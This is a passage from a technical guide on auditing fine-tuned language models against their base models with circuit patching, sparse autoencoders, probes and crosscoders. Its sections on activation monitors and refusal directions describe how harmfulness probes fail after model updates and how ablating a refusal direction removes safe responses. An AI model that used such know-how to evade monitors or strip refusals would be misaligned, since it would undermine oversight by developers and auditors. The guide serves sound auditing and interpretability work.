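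To support a claim of no change, the auditor would patch values from each model into the other and check that the outputs stay within the tolerance. Patching only the known components is not enough. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports an experiment that patched a fine-tuned model's values into the base model. Patching along the one plane of the activations under study raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while patching a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. An auditor who knew only about the plane would have concluded that nothing important had changed.

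Patching a whole layer at a time is a useful safeguard. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this between a base model and a version tuned on human preferences, and measures how much each layer shifts the model towards the preferred answer. The result also depends on which tokens in the prompt are patched. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how further training changed models' judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a text. From the middle layers onwards, patching the tokens after the text (the question and the cue for the answer) transferred the change between versions of the model, while patching the text's own tokens did not. A patched model also combines parts that were not trained together, so its accuracy may drop only because those parts work poorly together.

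### Changes in the connections

Two models can have the same heads in a circuit but connect them differently. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on mathematical tasks that the base models did badly, and extracted a circuit at each of several checkpoints. Patching every connection separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects. For each connection, they multiplied the difference in activations between a normal and an altered prompt by the gradient of the loss, averaged over five steps between the two. They kept the top 5% of connections and calculated a rate of change:

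Δ = (1/n) Σ (changes from checkpoint t to t + 1) / (number in the initial circuit)

On the three tasks they highlight, the rate was two to three times as high for connections as for nodes (heads and MLP layers). They present this as a contrast with Prakash and colleagues, who found mainly added heads, but comparing only heads would have missed most of the change in these models as well.

Some of the difference between the two rates probably comes from how they are measured. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does, so random variation in the scores will replace connections faster than nodes. The formula also adds up the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so a connection that drops out and later returns counts twice, even though it is in both the first and last circuits. For an audit, it is better to compare the base model directly with the successor, and to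 compare the result with the overlap between two searches of the base model.

Wang and colleagues also trained their models on the same tasks they examined, so their results are more relevant to behaviours a developer means to change than to those that should stay the same. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) likewise argue that when a task is entirely new to the base model, the components located before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that matter afterwards. Auditors mostly reuse circuits for tasks the base model can already do, but even these circuits can change. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to choose gendered pronouns, which it already did with more than 85% accuracy, and many of the important components still changed. Across their tasks, the attention components changed more than the MLP components.

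The type of training may also matter. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity* (2025) reports stronger and more varied activity along connections after online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it generates during training. Direct preference optimisation, which uses a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, had weaker or inconsistent effects.

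### Transfer across instruction tuning

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested whether circuits transfer between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and put a low or high number before each question, in a sentence about a slot machine. Their score, m, is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that matches the irrelevant number.

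To test a circuit C, they ran a control prompt without the number, kept the values in C, and replaced all the others with values from the prompt that contained the number. Faithfulness is then

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the whole network and ∅ is an empty circuit. A circuit that keeps m at its control value scores 1, and one that makes no difference scores 0. The following results are for the instruction-tuned models, with circuits of about 5% of the connections:

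| Model and anchor | Its own circuit | The base model's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, low | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| Qwen, high | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama, low | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Llama, high | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Random circuits scored about 0, so something carries over from the base model. But the base and instruction-tuned circuits shared 64 to 66% of their connections in every case, while the faithfulness of the transferred circuits ranged from 0.17 to 1.86, so the overlap barely helped predict how well a circuit would work. The score of 1.86 is not especially good, because it means that the circuit overshoots and that the rest of the model normally reduces its effect. The low score for Llama is also hard to interpret, because even the model's own circuit reached only 0.41.

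When Owusu and colleagues averaged over circuits of all sizes, transfer looked much better, at 0.90 to 0.98, but random circuits also scored about 0.25 despite recovering nothing at the 5% size. Half of the average comes from circuits that keep more than half of the connections, and these become faithful almost regardless of which connections they keep. An auditor should report the score at the circuit size the claim is about.

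As with entity tracking, the behaviour itself had changed. In the base version of Qwen, the irrelevant number lowered m by 1.28 on average for low anchors and 2.29 for high ones. After instruction tuning, the drops were 3.69 and 7.10. Faithfulness is calculated relative to each model's own drop, so it does not reflect this threefold increase.

### Choosing a measure

The measures in these studies test different parts of the argument from a shared component to unchanged behaviour:

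| Measure | How to calculate it | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node overlap | Share of the base circuit's heads that a new search finds in the successor | Whether the components are still part of the circuit | The heads may now do something else |
| Edge overlap | The same share for connections | Whether they are also connected as before | Very sensitive to the search method and cut-off |
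| Transferred faithfulness | Successor's score with only the old circuit, divided by its full score | Whether the old components are still enough | Misses changes that affect circuit and model equally |
| Effect of each head | Change in the score on ablating the head, compared between models | Whether the successor uses each component in the same way | Misses new components and joint effects |

Circuit overlap can be misleading whether it is high or low. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), an automatically found circuit contained at least 90% of the components of the known circuit for indirect object identification but had a faithfulness of 0%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two circuits in one model that both do this task perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%. Low overlap between the circuits found in a base model and its successor could therefore mean that the searches found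 two different circuits that both models have.

The important heads can also change while the behaviour stays stable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks which heads make verbs agree with their subjects over the pretraining of several models. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 accounted for almost all of this behaviour early on, but a head in layer 13 later became the most important. Pretraining is much longer than most fine-tuning, so an audit may find such replacements less often.

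Even if two models' circuits overlap completely, their computations may differ. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained small adapters to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, for four behaviours in eight models. The resulting circuits were on average about an eighth the size of those the best standard search found in the original models, with similar accuracy. Typically, all of their connections were already in the original model's circuit, but Senthil Kumar warns that this does not prove the computation is the same, because the weights have changed.

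Senthil Kumar therefore compared outputs as well. The new circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. That agreement is close enough for studying how the original model works, but an auditor who allows fewer than 2% of answers to change would reject it. The adapted models' perplexity on unrelated text, a measure of prediction error, also rose by a median of 9%.

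Comparing the effect of each head comes closest to testing whether the successor uses the circuit in the same way. The "circuit distance" of Chen and colleagues does something similar for connections, adding up the absolute differences between the sizes of each connection's effect in the two models. For an audit, this measure has the problem that it ignores the sign of an effect, so a connection that used to help and now hurts by the same amount adds nothing to the distance. The errors of thousands of small estimates also add up, so the distance is above zero even between two measurements of the same model. Keeping the signs and running an equivalence test on each head avoids both problems. For the 72 heads in Llama-7B, with about 1,070 prompts per head in each model, this would take roughly 154,000 runs.

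The auditor should also ablate heads in groups. Senthil Kumar tested all pairs of connections in 48 circuits, and every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects. If two heads can replace each other, removing either one alone may have no effect in either model, even if fine-tuning has changed what happens when both are removed.

Testing only the heads that changed most is a poor way to save time, because in the four models in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, the layers that changed most were mostly not the ones with the components that mattered for the task. In the same study, fine-tuning on one task could make a model worse at another when the two tasks relied on many of the same components. An auditor can therefore set better priorities by extracting a circuit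 for the new task and starting with the behaviours whose circuits overlap with it most. Circuits of heads and MLP layers overlap a good deal even for unrelated tasks, so the ranking of behaviours by overlap is more informative than any single overlap figure.

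## Reusing the base model's features and probes

Researchers have worked out circuits for only a few behaviours, so an auditor has no circuit to reuse for most of the list. Trained SAEs and probes are easier to find. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's activations. Fine-tuning normally leaves the size of the residual stream unchanged, so the auditor can freeze either tool and apply it to the successor. The unchanged size also means that the tool still produces numbers when it no longer fits the successor's activations, so the auditor has to check the fit before interpreting them.

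### Whether the dictionary still fits

The auditor runs both models on the same text and records the residual stream at the layer the SAE was built for. The SAE's encoder gives every latent a score, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the active ones. Before looking at any single latent, the auditor should compare these numbers between the models:

- The fraction of variance unexplained, FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖², where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and μ the mean activation. Zero is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean.
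- The loss recovered, (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀), where H is the model's normal loss, H* the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ the loss when zeros replace them.
- The average number of active latents per token (L0).

*Aligned Training* (2026) gives the second formula, and reports the first as explained variance, which is 1 − FVU.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes an early test, from 2024, in which Connor Kissane and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on base models to the chat versions of those models. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. On the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's SAE poorly reconstructed the activations of the chat model, whose weights differ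 unusually much from the base model's.

The Mistral percentages make the reconstruction look closer to perfect than it is, because they are measured against setting the activations to zero, which raises that model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37. The missing 1.15% of that increase is about 0.10, which makes perplexity roughly 10% worse, compared with about 9% for the chat model's own SAE. The percentages also exclude activations with extremely large norms, which an SAE from the other model reconstructs badly. These are fewer than 1% of activations and occur mostly on the first token and on line breaks.

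An auditor interested in refusals should therefore also measure the refusal rate while SAE reconstructions replace the activations. If the base model stops refusing when its own SAE is used this way, the SAE misses something that refusals depend on, so the auditor cannot use its latents to show that refusals are unchanged.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) illustrates why L0 matters as well. The paper applies Google's published SAEs to copies of Gemma 3 1B in which some weights are set to zero. Removing half the weights by magnitude raised the FVU from 0.011 to 0.077, so the SAE still explained 92% of the variance, but L0 fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Another method of removing half the weights left L0 at 11.0 and the FVU at 0.024. Checking L0 doesn't help with a TopK SAE, which keeps the k highest-scoring latents on every token, because L0 stays close to k however the model changes.

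Sometimes the dictionary clearly doesn't fit the fine-tuned model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports an FVU above 1 after standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had altered the basis of the representation space. A shift in the activations' mean or scale could also push the FVU that high, so it is worth correcting for both and recalculating the FVU before discarding the dictionary.

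### Separating a poor fit from a changed model

FVU can also rise because the text is different, since an SAE trained on web pages may do badly on chat transcripts even in the model it was trained on. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the text separately from the effect of changing the model. They trained TopK SAEs at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, of which 100 could be active on a token. They applied each SAE to the base model on pretraining text, the base model on chat text, and the chat model on chat text.

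Switching to chat text raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%. An auditor who compared the base model on web text with the successor on chat text would have attributed both increases to fine-tuning. The Qwen sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost little accuracy in either step, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in the training data of Qwen's base models.

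They also trained new SAEs on the chat models, to see how good a fit was possible. The base models' SAEs did about 9% worse than these. For an audit, such a comparison helps to interpret a bad FVU. If a new SAE fits the successor well and the old one does not, the old dictionary is out of date. The successor may still answer every prompt as before, since later layers could have adjusted to the new activations. If the old SAE fits both models about equally well but different latents are active on the same tokens, a poor fit is no longer a good explanation. (An auditor can also train one dictionary on both models from the start.)

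### Old latents with new activity

Galichin and colleagues argue that this second pattern, which they call feature drift, is common. In feature drift, the chat model still uses the base model's features, but they activate in different contexts or with different strength.

A base model's SAE might fit the chat model simply because the two models' activations are nearly the same. To test this, the researchers ran both models on identical tokens and kept only those on which the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. They then calculated two ratios:

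- Explained ratio: the SAE's squared error on the chat activation, divided by the squared distance between the chat and base activations.
- Intersection ratio: the number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either.

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE captured something about the chat model that a copy of the base activation would have missed. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents in each model, that means 18 to 67 were shared. These figures are for the tokens that changed most, so drift on a typical token is probably smaller.

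The researchers then studied refusals in Gemma-2-2B. For each latent of the base model's SAE, they measured how much more active it was on harmful than on harmless instructions, separately in the base model and the chat model. They took the top 64 latents for each model, and only five were in both sets. They then used each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. The approximations were rough, with a cosine similarity to the true direction of 0.51 for the latents chosen in the chat model and 0.34 for those chosen in the base model.

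Removing the rough direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Removing the direction built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-list direction to harmless prompts made the chat model refuse about half of them, while adding the base-list direction made it refuse fewer than 5%.

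An auditor who chose latents by their activity in the base model would therefore have watched mostly the wrong ones, even though the dictionary contained better ones. Formatting may partly explain the difference between the lists, because the base model had no chat template and the researchers read its activations at a line break instead. Instruction tuning is also meant to add refusals, so a successor fine-tuned on arithmetic may drift less. Still, the auditor should rank the latents again in the successor rather than rely on the old list or names.

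### Small shifts and large changes in latents

How much the latents seem to change depends heavily on how the auditor measures them. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, in its instruction-tuned version, separately on four tasks. Before and after training, Chopra compared the raw activations and the latents of a published SAE with 262,144 entries, using about 100 test examples for most tasks. The final cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26 were:

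| Training data | Raw activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (logical inference) | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusals) | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide substantial semantic drift. That may be right, but the gap could have other explanations. One is that a cosine of 0.96 is a bigger change than it looks. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine are 16° apart, and their difference is 28% as long as either vector.

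Much of an activation may also be common to all tokens. Suppose this common part makes up 90% of the squared length and fine-tuning does not change it. If the rest has a cosine of only 0.6 between the models, the overall cosine is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The SAE subtracts a fixed vector before encoding, which removes much of the common part. Its latents could therefore show the larger change in the rest.

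Thresholds can then magnify any change. In Chopra's SAE, a latent is active only if its score exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. If the threshold is 5.0 and fine-tuning lowers the score from 5.1 to 4.9, the latent's value drops from 5.1 to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much such switching contributes to the change in the next layer's latents when one latent is removed. In TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change, counting only the cases where at least one switched. In an SAE whose latents rise smoothly from zero, they accounted for 5%. Li did not study fine-tuning, but Chopra's SAE has the same kind of jump as the TopK SAEs.

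Changing the wording has similar effects. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which latents of a GPT-2 SAE stayed active. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Allowing more latents per token improved the reconstruction but made rare latents less reliable, so a low FVU does not guarantee stable latents. In Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), *Beyond a Bag of Features*, even putting an adjective before a noun switched off some of the latents that had been active on the noun. Before drawing conclusions from differences in latent activations between models, an auditor needs to know how much those activations change in the base model when only the wording changes.

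To find out how much of Chopra's drop the thresholds explain, one could:

1. Subtract the base model's mean activation from both models' activations and calculate the raw cosine again.
2. Compare the latents' scores before the thresholds apply.
3. For each token, measure the distance between the two models' activations. Add a vector of that length, in an unrelated direction, to the base activation, and run the SAE on the result.

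The third step is the most informative. If unrelated shifts of the same size also lower the latent cosine to about 0.56, there is no sign that fine-tuning affected the latents in particular. If they lower it only to 0.8, fine-tuning has moved the activations in directions to which the latents are especially sensitive. The unrelated directions should come from real variation, such as differences between paraphrases, because completely random vectors may not resemble any activations the model produces. Chopra compared directions of drift with one another but did not include this control or measure whether the models' behaviour had changed.

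Chopra also sorted the affected latents by topic and found many related to code, although neither arithmetic nor logical inference involves programming. At layer 22, however, this finding is based on only five of 20 latents for arithmetic and four of ten for inference. Chopra also found that training on refusals flipped 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method picks the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of drift, so these counts only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

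### Probes that survive a rotation

Tsatsos found the opposite: the activations changed considerably, but the probes still worked. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe to tell unsafe from safe prompts and applied it, unchanged, to two successors. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its larger R1 model (distillation), and the other was an instruction-tuned version from the base model's developer.

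The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 in which safe prompts contain the same alarming words as unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The probe computes a score w·x + b from an activation x, averaged over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos measured its AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, on types of prompt that the probe had not seen in training. The safety direction is the mean activation on unsafe prompts minus the mean on safe ones, and the table gives the angle by which it rotated:

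| Base model (AUC) | Distilled: change in AUC | Rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The angle did not predict the change in AUC. It was also not unusual. Tsatsos built directions from 38 unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts.

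This is partly because the score depends only on movement along w, so the activations can move any distance at right angles to w without changing it. If rotation by an angle θ were the only problem and the two groups of prompts formed equal round clouds, the probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the distance between them. For the distilled models that would be 82 to 86%, but the probes kept 88 to 98%.

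AUC also falls only slightly when separation decreases. The distilled Llama's own probe has an AUC of 0.930, and under the same assumptions, a 35° rotation would lower it only to about 0.886.

Tsatsos describes the accuracy as similar but does not claim equivalence. The 95% interval for the distilled Llama model runs from −0.034 to +0.012, so an auditor with a tolerance of 0.02 could not report "no change". Tsatsos also warns that the intervals are too narrow because the test folds share training data.

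### What the probe reads

A probe for harmful requests may just be detecting alarming words, in which case the fact that it still works is little evidence about the model. Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers on the text alone. The best of them, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. The gap was smaller on OR-Bench, a benchmark the probes had not been trained on, where the text classifier reached 0.640 and the four probes between 0.669 and 0.840.

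OR-Bench includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29 to 42% of these prompts in the base models and 38 to 68% in the distilled models. AUC barely reflects such a change because it depends on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. If a developer uses the probe to block requests, the successor's users could have many more harmless requests blocked even though AUC has not fallen. An auditor should compare false alarms and missed cases at the threshold in use, along with AUC.

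### Probes that fail, and how to repair them

Other frozen probes do much worse. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for four properties after updating the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Storing the weights at lower precision rarely mattered. After LoRA fine-tuning, however, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests, and in 54% when LoRA was combined with low-precision weights. Merging the LoRA correction into the weights gave almost the same result as running it separately.

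Drops of that size were much more common for some properties than for others. Across all updates, they occurred in 57% of the tests for personal information, 36% for harmfulness and 8% for a probe that Duan calls "refusal-compliance". Duan's results need not contradict those of Tsatsos, because their methods differed. Tsatsos picked the best layer for each probe and averaged over eight tokens, while Duan used six fixed layers and read a single token.

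*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) found that the direction separating true from false statements was much the same before and after instruction tuning, and that the direction from one model also worked for interventions in the other. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's version had little effect in the tuned model. So the successful transfer of a truthfulness direction is weak evidence that a refusal direction will also transfer.

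New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. The information was usually still there, but the old probes no longer read it properly. Duan also tried realigning the updated models' activations with the base model's, without any labels, for 111 of the failed probes, and this repaired all of them.

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and used it to carry over a direction. When the map was trained on ordinary questions, a refusal direction carried between instruction-tuned models had 54% of the effect of the target's own direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, without labels, to the training data raised this to 102%, while random directions had at most 1%. Directions for truthful answers and sentiment also carried over well between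 base and instruction-tuned models.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each activation by its angles to the activations on a few hundred fixed example prompts and train the probe on those angles, which avoids fitting a map. These probes held up better than standard ones after model updates but could still fail when moved to an unrelated model. On TruthfulQA, the average AUC was 0.891 within a model and 0.725 after a transfer, although the target models still contained the relevant information.

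Repairing a probe removes some of the drift the auditor is looking for, so the auditor should report the frozen probe's result as well as the repaired one. A large gap between them means that the successor still contains the information but encodes it differently.

### Reading information and using it

Neither the drop in Chopra's latents nor the rotation in Tsatsos's models measures a change in behaviour. As with attention heads, a large shift may have no effect, while a small one can make the model answer a request it used to refuse if it was already nearly undecided.

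A working probe shows that the activations still indicate whether a request is harmful, but not that the model behaves as before. The successor may represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, or a direction may remain in the activations while its effect on the output changes. Duan's "refusal-compliance" probe remained accurate in most tests, although one of the adapters was trained on refusal and safety behaviour. Its labels record whether the prompt is safe, not whether the model refused it, so the probe could be perfectly accurate at any refusal rate.

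To learn whether the successor uses the information as before, the auditor has to intervene. For refusals, the auditor adds the base model's refusal direction at the same strength to both models on the same harmless requests, then tests whether refusals rise equally in both, within the tolerance. Removing the direction on harmful requests tests the opposite effect. Armstrong and colleagues' 102% does not measure this agreement because, like a circuit's faithfulness, it is relative to the target model itself.

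## Training one dictionary on both models

An SAE trained on the base model has no latents for features that fine-tuning added. In the successor, those features end up in the reconstruction error or in latents that fit them badly. The crosscoders of Lindsey and colleagues can represent the features of either model because they learn one dictionary from both. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders the standard instrument of model diffing. Their latents can be specific to the base model, specific to the successor or shared by both. The shared latents matter most for a claim that the model has not changed.

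### One activation and two directions

The auditor runs both models on the same text and records their activations, h_base and h_succ, at the same layer and token. For each latent j, the encoder combines the two into one number:

f_j = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base + e_j,succ · h_succ + b_j)

ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder has two directions for each latent, and rebuilds each model's activation with its own:

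ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + c_base

ĥ_succ = Σ f_j d_j,succ + c_succ

Training adjusts all the vectors and constants (e, b, d and c) to make both reconstructions accurate while keeping few latents active. If a latent for harmful requests has f = 5 on some token, it adds 5 × d_base to one reconstruction and 5 × d_succ to the other. If fine-tuning halved the feature's strength everywhere, d_succ should be half as long as d_base. If only the successor has the feature, d_base should be close to zero.

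The usual way to sort latents therefore compares the lengths (norms) of the two directions:

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j,succ‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,succ‖, ‖d_j,base‖))

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies a latent as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and successor-only if it is at least 0.9. The paper uses the term "chat-only" for the last group because its successor is a chat model. A latent with norms of 0.9 in the successor and 0.1 in the base model has Δ = ½ (1 + 0.8/0.9) = 0.94, so it is successor-only.

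These limits are fairly loose. A latent still counts as shared if one direction is 20% shorter than the other. About 11,000 of the 73,728 latents in one of the crosscoders fell into none of the three classes. Some of those may never be active, but others could be features that fine-tuning made stronger or weaker, so an auditor should list them too. Scaling both models' activations to the same average size first also helps. Minder and colleagues' chat model had larger activations overall, which pushed its shared latents towards the successor's end of the scale.

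Other papers divide ‖d_succ‖ by the sum of the two norms. That gives 0.90 for the same latent, so cut-offs for one formula do not apply to the other.

### Successor-only latents that the base model also has

The first crosscoders kept latents sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,succ‖) to the loss for every latent. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared feature look new:

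- **Complete shrinkage.** If a feature is weaker in the base model, shrinking its base direction to zero may save more in penalty than it costs in accuracy. The feature is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the error.
- **Latent decoupling.** The crosscoder can replace one shared latent with a base-only latent and a successor-only latent that are active together. The reconstructions are the same, and so is the penalty, because the two norms add up to the same total.

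To detect both, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes the successor's direction for a latent and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations over many tokens:

β_base = argmin_β Σ ‖β f_j d_j,succ − h_base‖²

This has an exact solution, β = Σ f_j (d · h) / (‖d‖² Σ f_j²), so it needs no further training. The auditor repeats the calculation with the successor's activations and takes the ratio ν = β_base / β_succ. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the successor, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

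Suppose the latent with Δ = 0.94 has β_base = 0.45 and β_succ = 0.9. The ratio is 0.5, so the base model had the feature too. It may have had it at half the strength, or at full strength on half of the tokens where the latent is active, because β reflects both strength and frequency. A small ratio is weaker evidence that the base model had the feature, because a direction that is new in the successor can still overlap with other features of the base model.

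Applying the same calculation to parts of the base model's activations shows what went wrong. If the feature appears in the reconstruction error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, the cause is decoupling, in which other latents represent the feature.

Minder and colleagues then compared the L1 crosscoder with one that uses BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text. For an average of 100 active latents per token, it keeps the top 100 × n over n tokens. BatchTopK puts no direct penalty on norms, so training has no reason to shrink a useful base direction to zero. Splitting a shared latent in two also uses up two of the available places instead of one. They trained both kinds on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, then repeated the comparison on four other pairs. In the table, a successor-only latent is false if ν is above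 0.6:

| Successor | L1: successor-only latents | False | BatchTopK: successor-only latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, fine-tuned on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

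The cut-off of 0.6 is loose enough that the latent in the example would pass it. With a stricter cut-off of 0.2, only 13 of the 3,176 latents from the L1 crosscoder for Gemma were specific to the chat model, compared with 301 of the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

BatchTopK clearly gives more trustworthy successor-only latents, but it found none for the two models in the last two rows, even though both had been trained further. An auditor who took the absence of these latents as a sign of unchanged behaviour would have passed both models.

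### What "shared" leaves open

A shared latent has one direction for each model, and the two are similar in length but may point different ways. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 90% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% did, which leaves roughly 24,000 at or below 0.9. At a similarity of 0.9, the directions are 26° apart, and the difference between them is 45% as long as either one. Some of the difference in direction may be noise from latents that were rarely active in training. A second crosscoder, trained on the base model and a harmlessly fine-tuned control, would show how much difference to expect.

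Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic) interpret low or negative cosine similarities as a sign that the two models use a feature differently, much as Lindsey and colleagues did. When they simulated activations with known features and rotated some of the shared ones, the cosines fell as expected. The simulation supports the geometric part of their interpretation, but it has no outputs, so it cannot show whether a rotation affects behaviour.

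In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) use the angle as well as the norms to classify shared latents as preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six methods that learn from people's preferences between answers. KTO and ORPO left the most latents shared. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores the answers, Llama-3.2-3B went from 6.33 to 6.31 after KTO and to 2.12 after ORPO, so a high share of shared latents did not guarantee that the score held up.

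The finer classes do somewhat better. After ORPO, many shared latents were attenuated, which fits the collapse. A third method, DPO, rotated shared latents and made it harder to distinguish preferred from rejected answers with a probe, yet the Llama model's MT-Bench score rose slightly, to 6.45. Sinha and colleagues did no ablation or patching, so their results don't establish that attenuation caused the collapse, or that the rotation was harmless for behaviours MT-Bench doesn't test.

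### Changes in when a feature is active

Another limitation of the crosscoder's design is that each latent has one activation for both models, so it cannot be active in the base model and inactive in the successor. Suppose a feature has the same direction in both models, with length 1, and on some token its strength is 10 in the base model and 0 in the successor. The best single value is f = 5, which is wrong by 5 in each model. The squared error is 25 + 25 = 50, half of what it would be without the latent. The crosscoder can remove the remaining error only by using other latents, such as a base-only latent with the same direction.

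This matters for refusals because the successor might stop recognising disguised requests as harmful while still recognising blunt ones. The latent for harmful requests could then have equal norms and a cosine of 1 across the two models, and the auditor would find the change only in the reconstruction error or in another latent.

Minder and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma. Their L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of latents, one base-only and one chat-only, with almost the same direction (a cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, which looks like the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues described. A crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new activation pattern, which the researchers call a significant limitation.

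Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Using crosscoders, they found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to the base model and to its successor, often about the same topics, such as chatbot behaviour. In a simulation where both models had the same features but some of these were rarely active together, the crosscoder also represented those features as exclusive, in equal numbers for both models. They consider this a plausible explanation for at least part of the symmetry in real models. An auditor who sees similar latents on both exclusive lists should therefore suspect that they represent one feature whose use has changed.

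Latent scaling can help here if the auditor applies it to shared latents on the relevant prompts. Suppose the latent for harmful requests is equally active on 10,000 tokens, 200 of them from disguised requests, and the successor has lost the feature on those 200. The successor's coefficient is still 98% of the base model's over all the tokens, but it is zero over those 200. The auditor should use each model's own direction to avoid mistaking a rotation for a loss. A frozen base SAE is a useful second check because it computes separate activations for each model.

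### Behaviour in the reconstruction error

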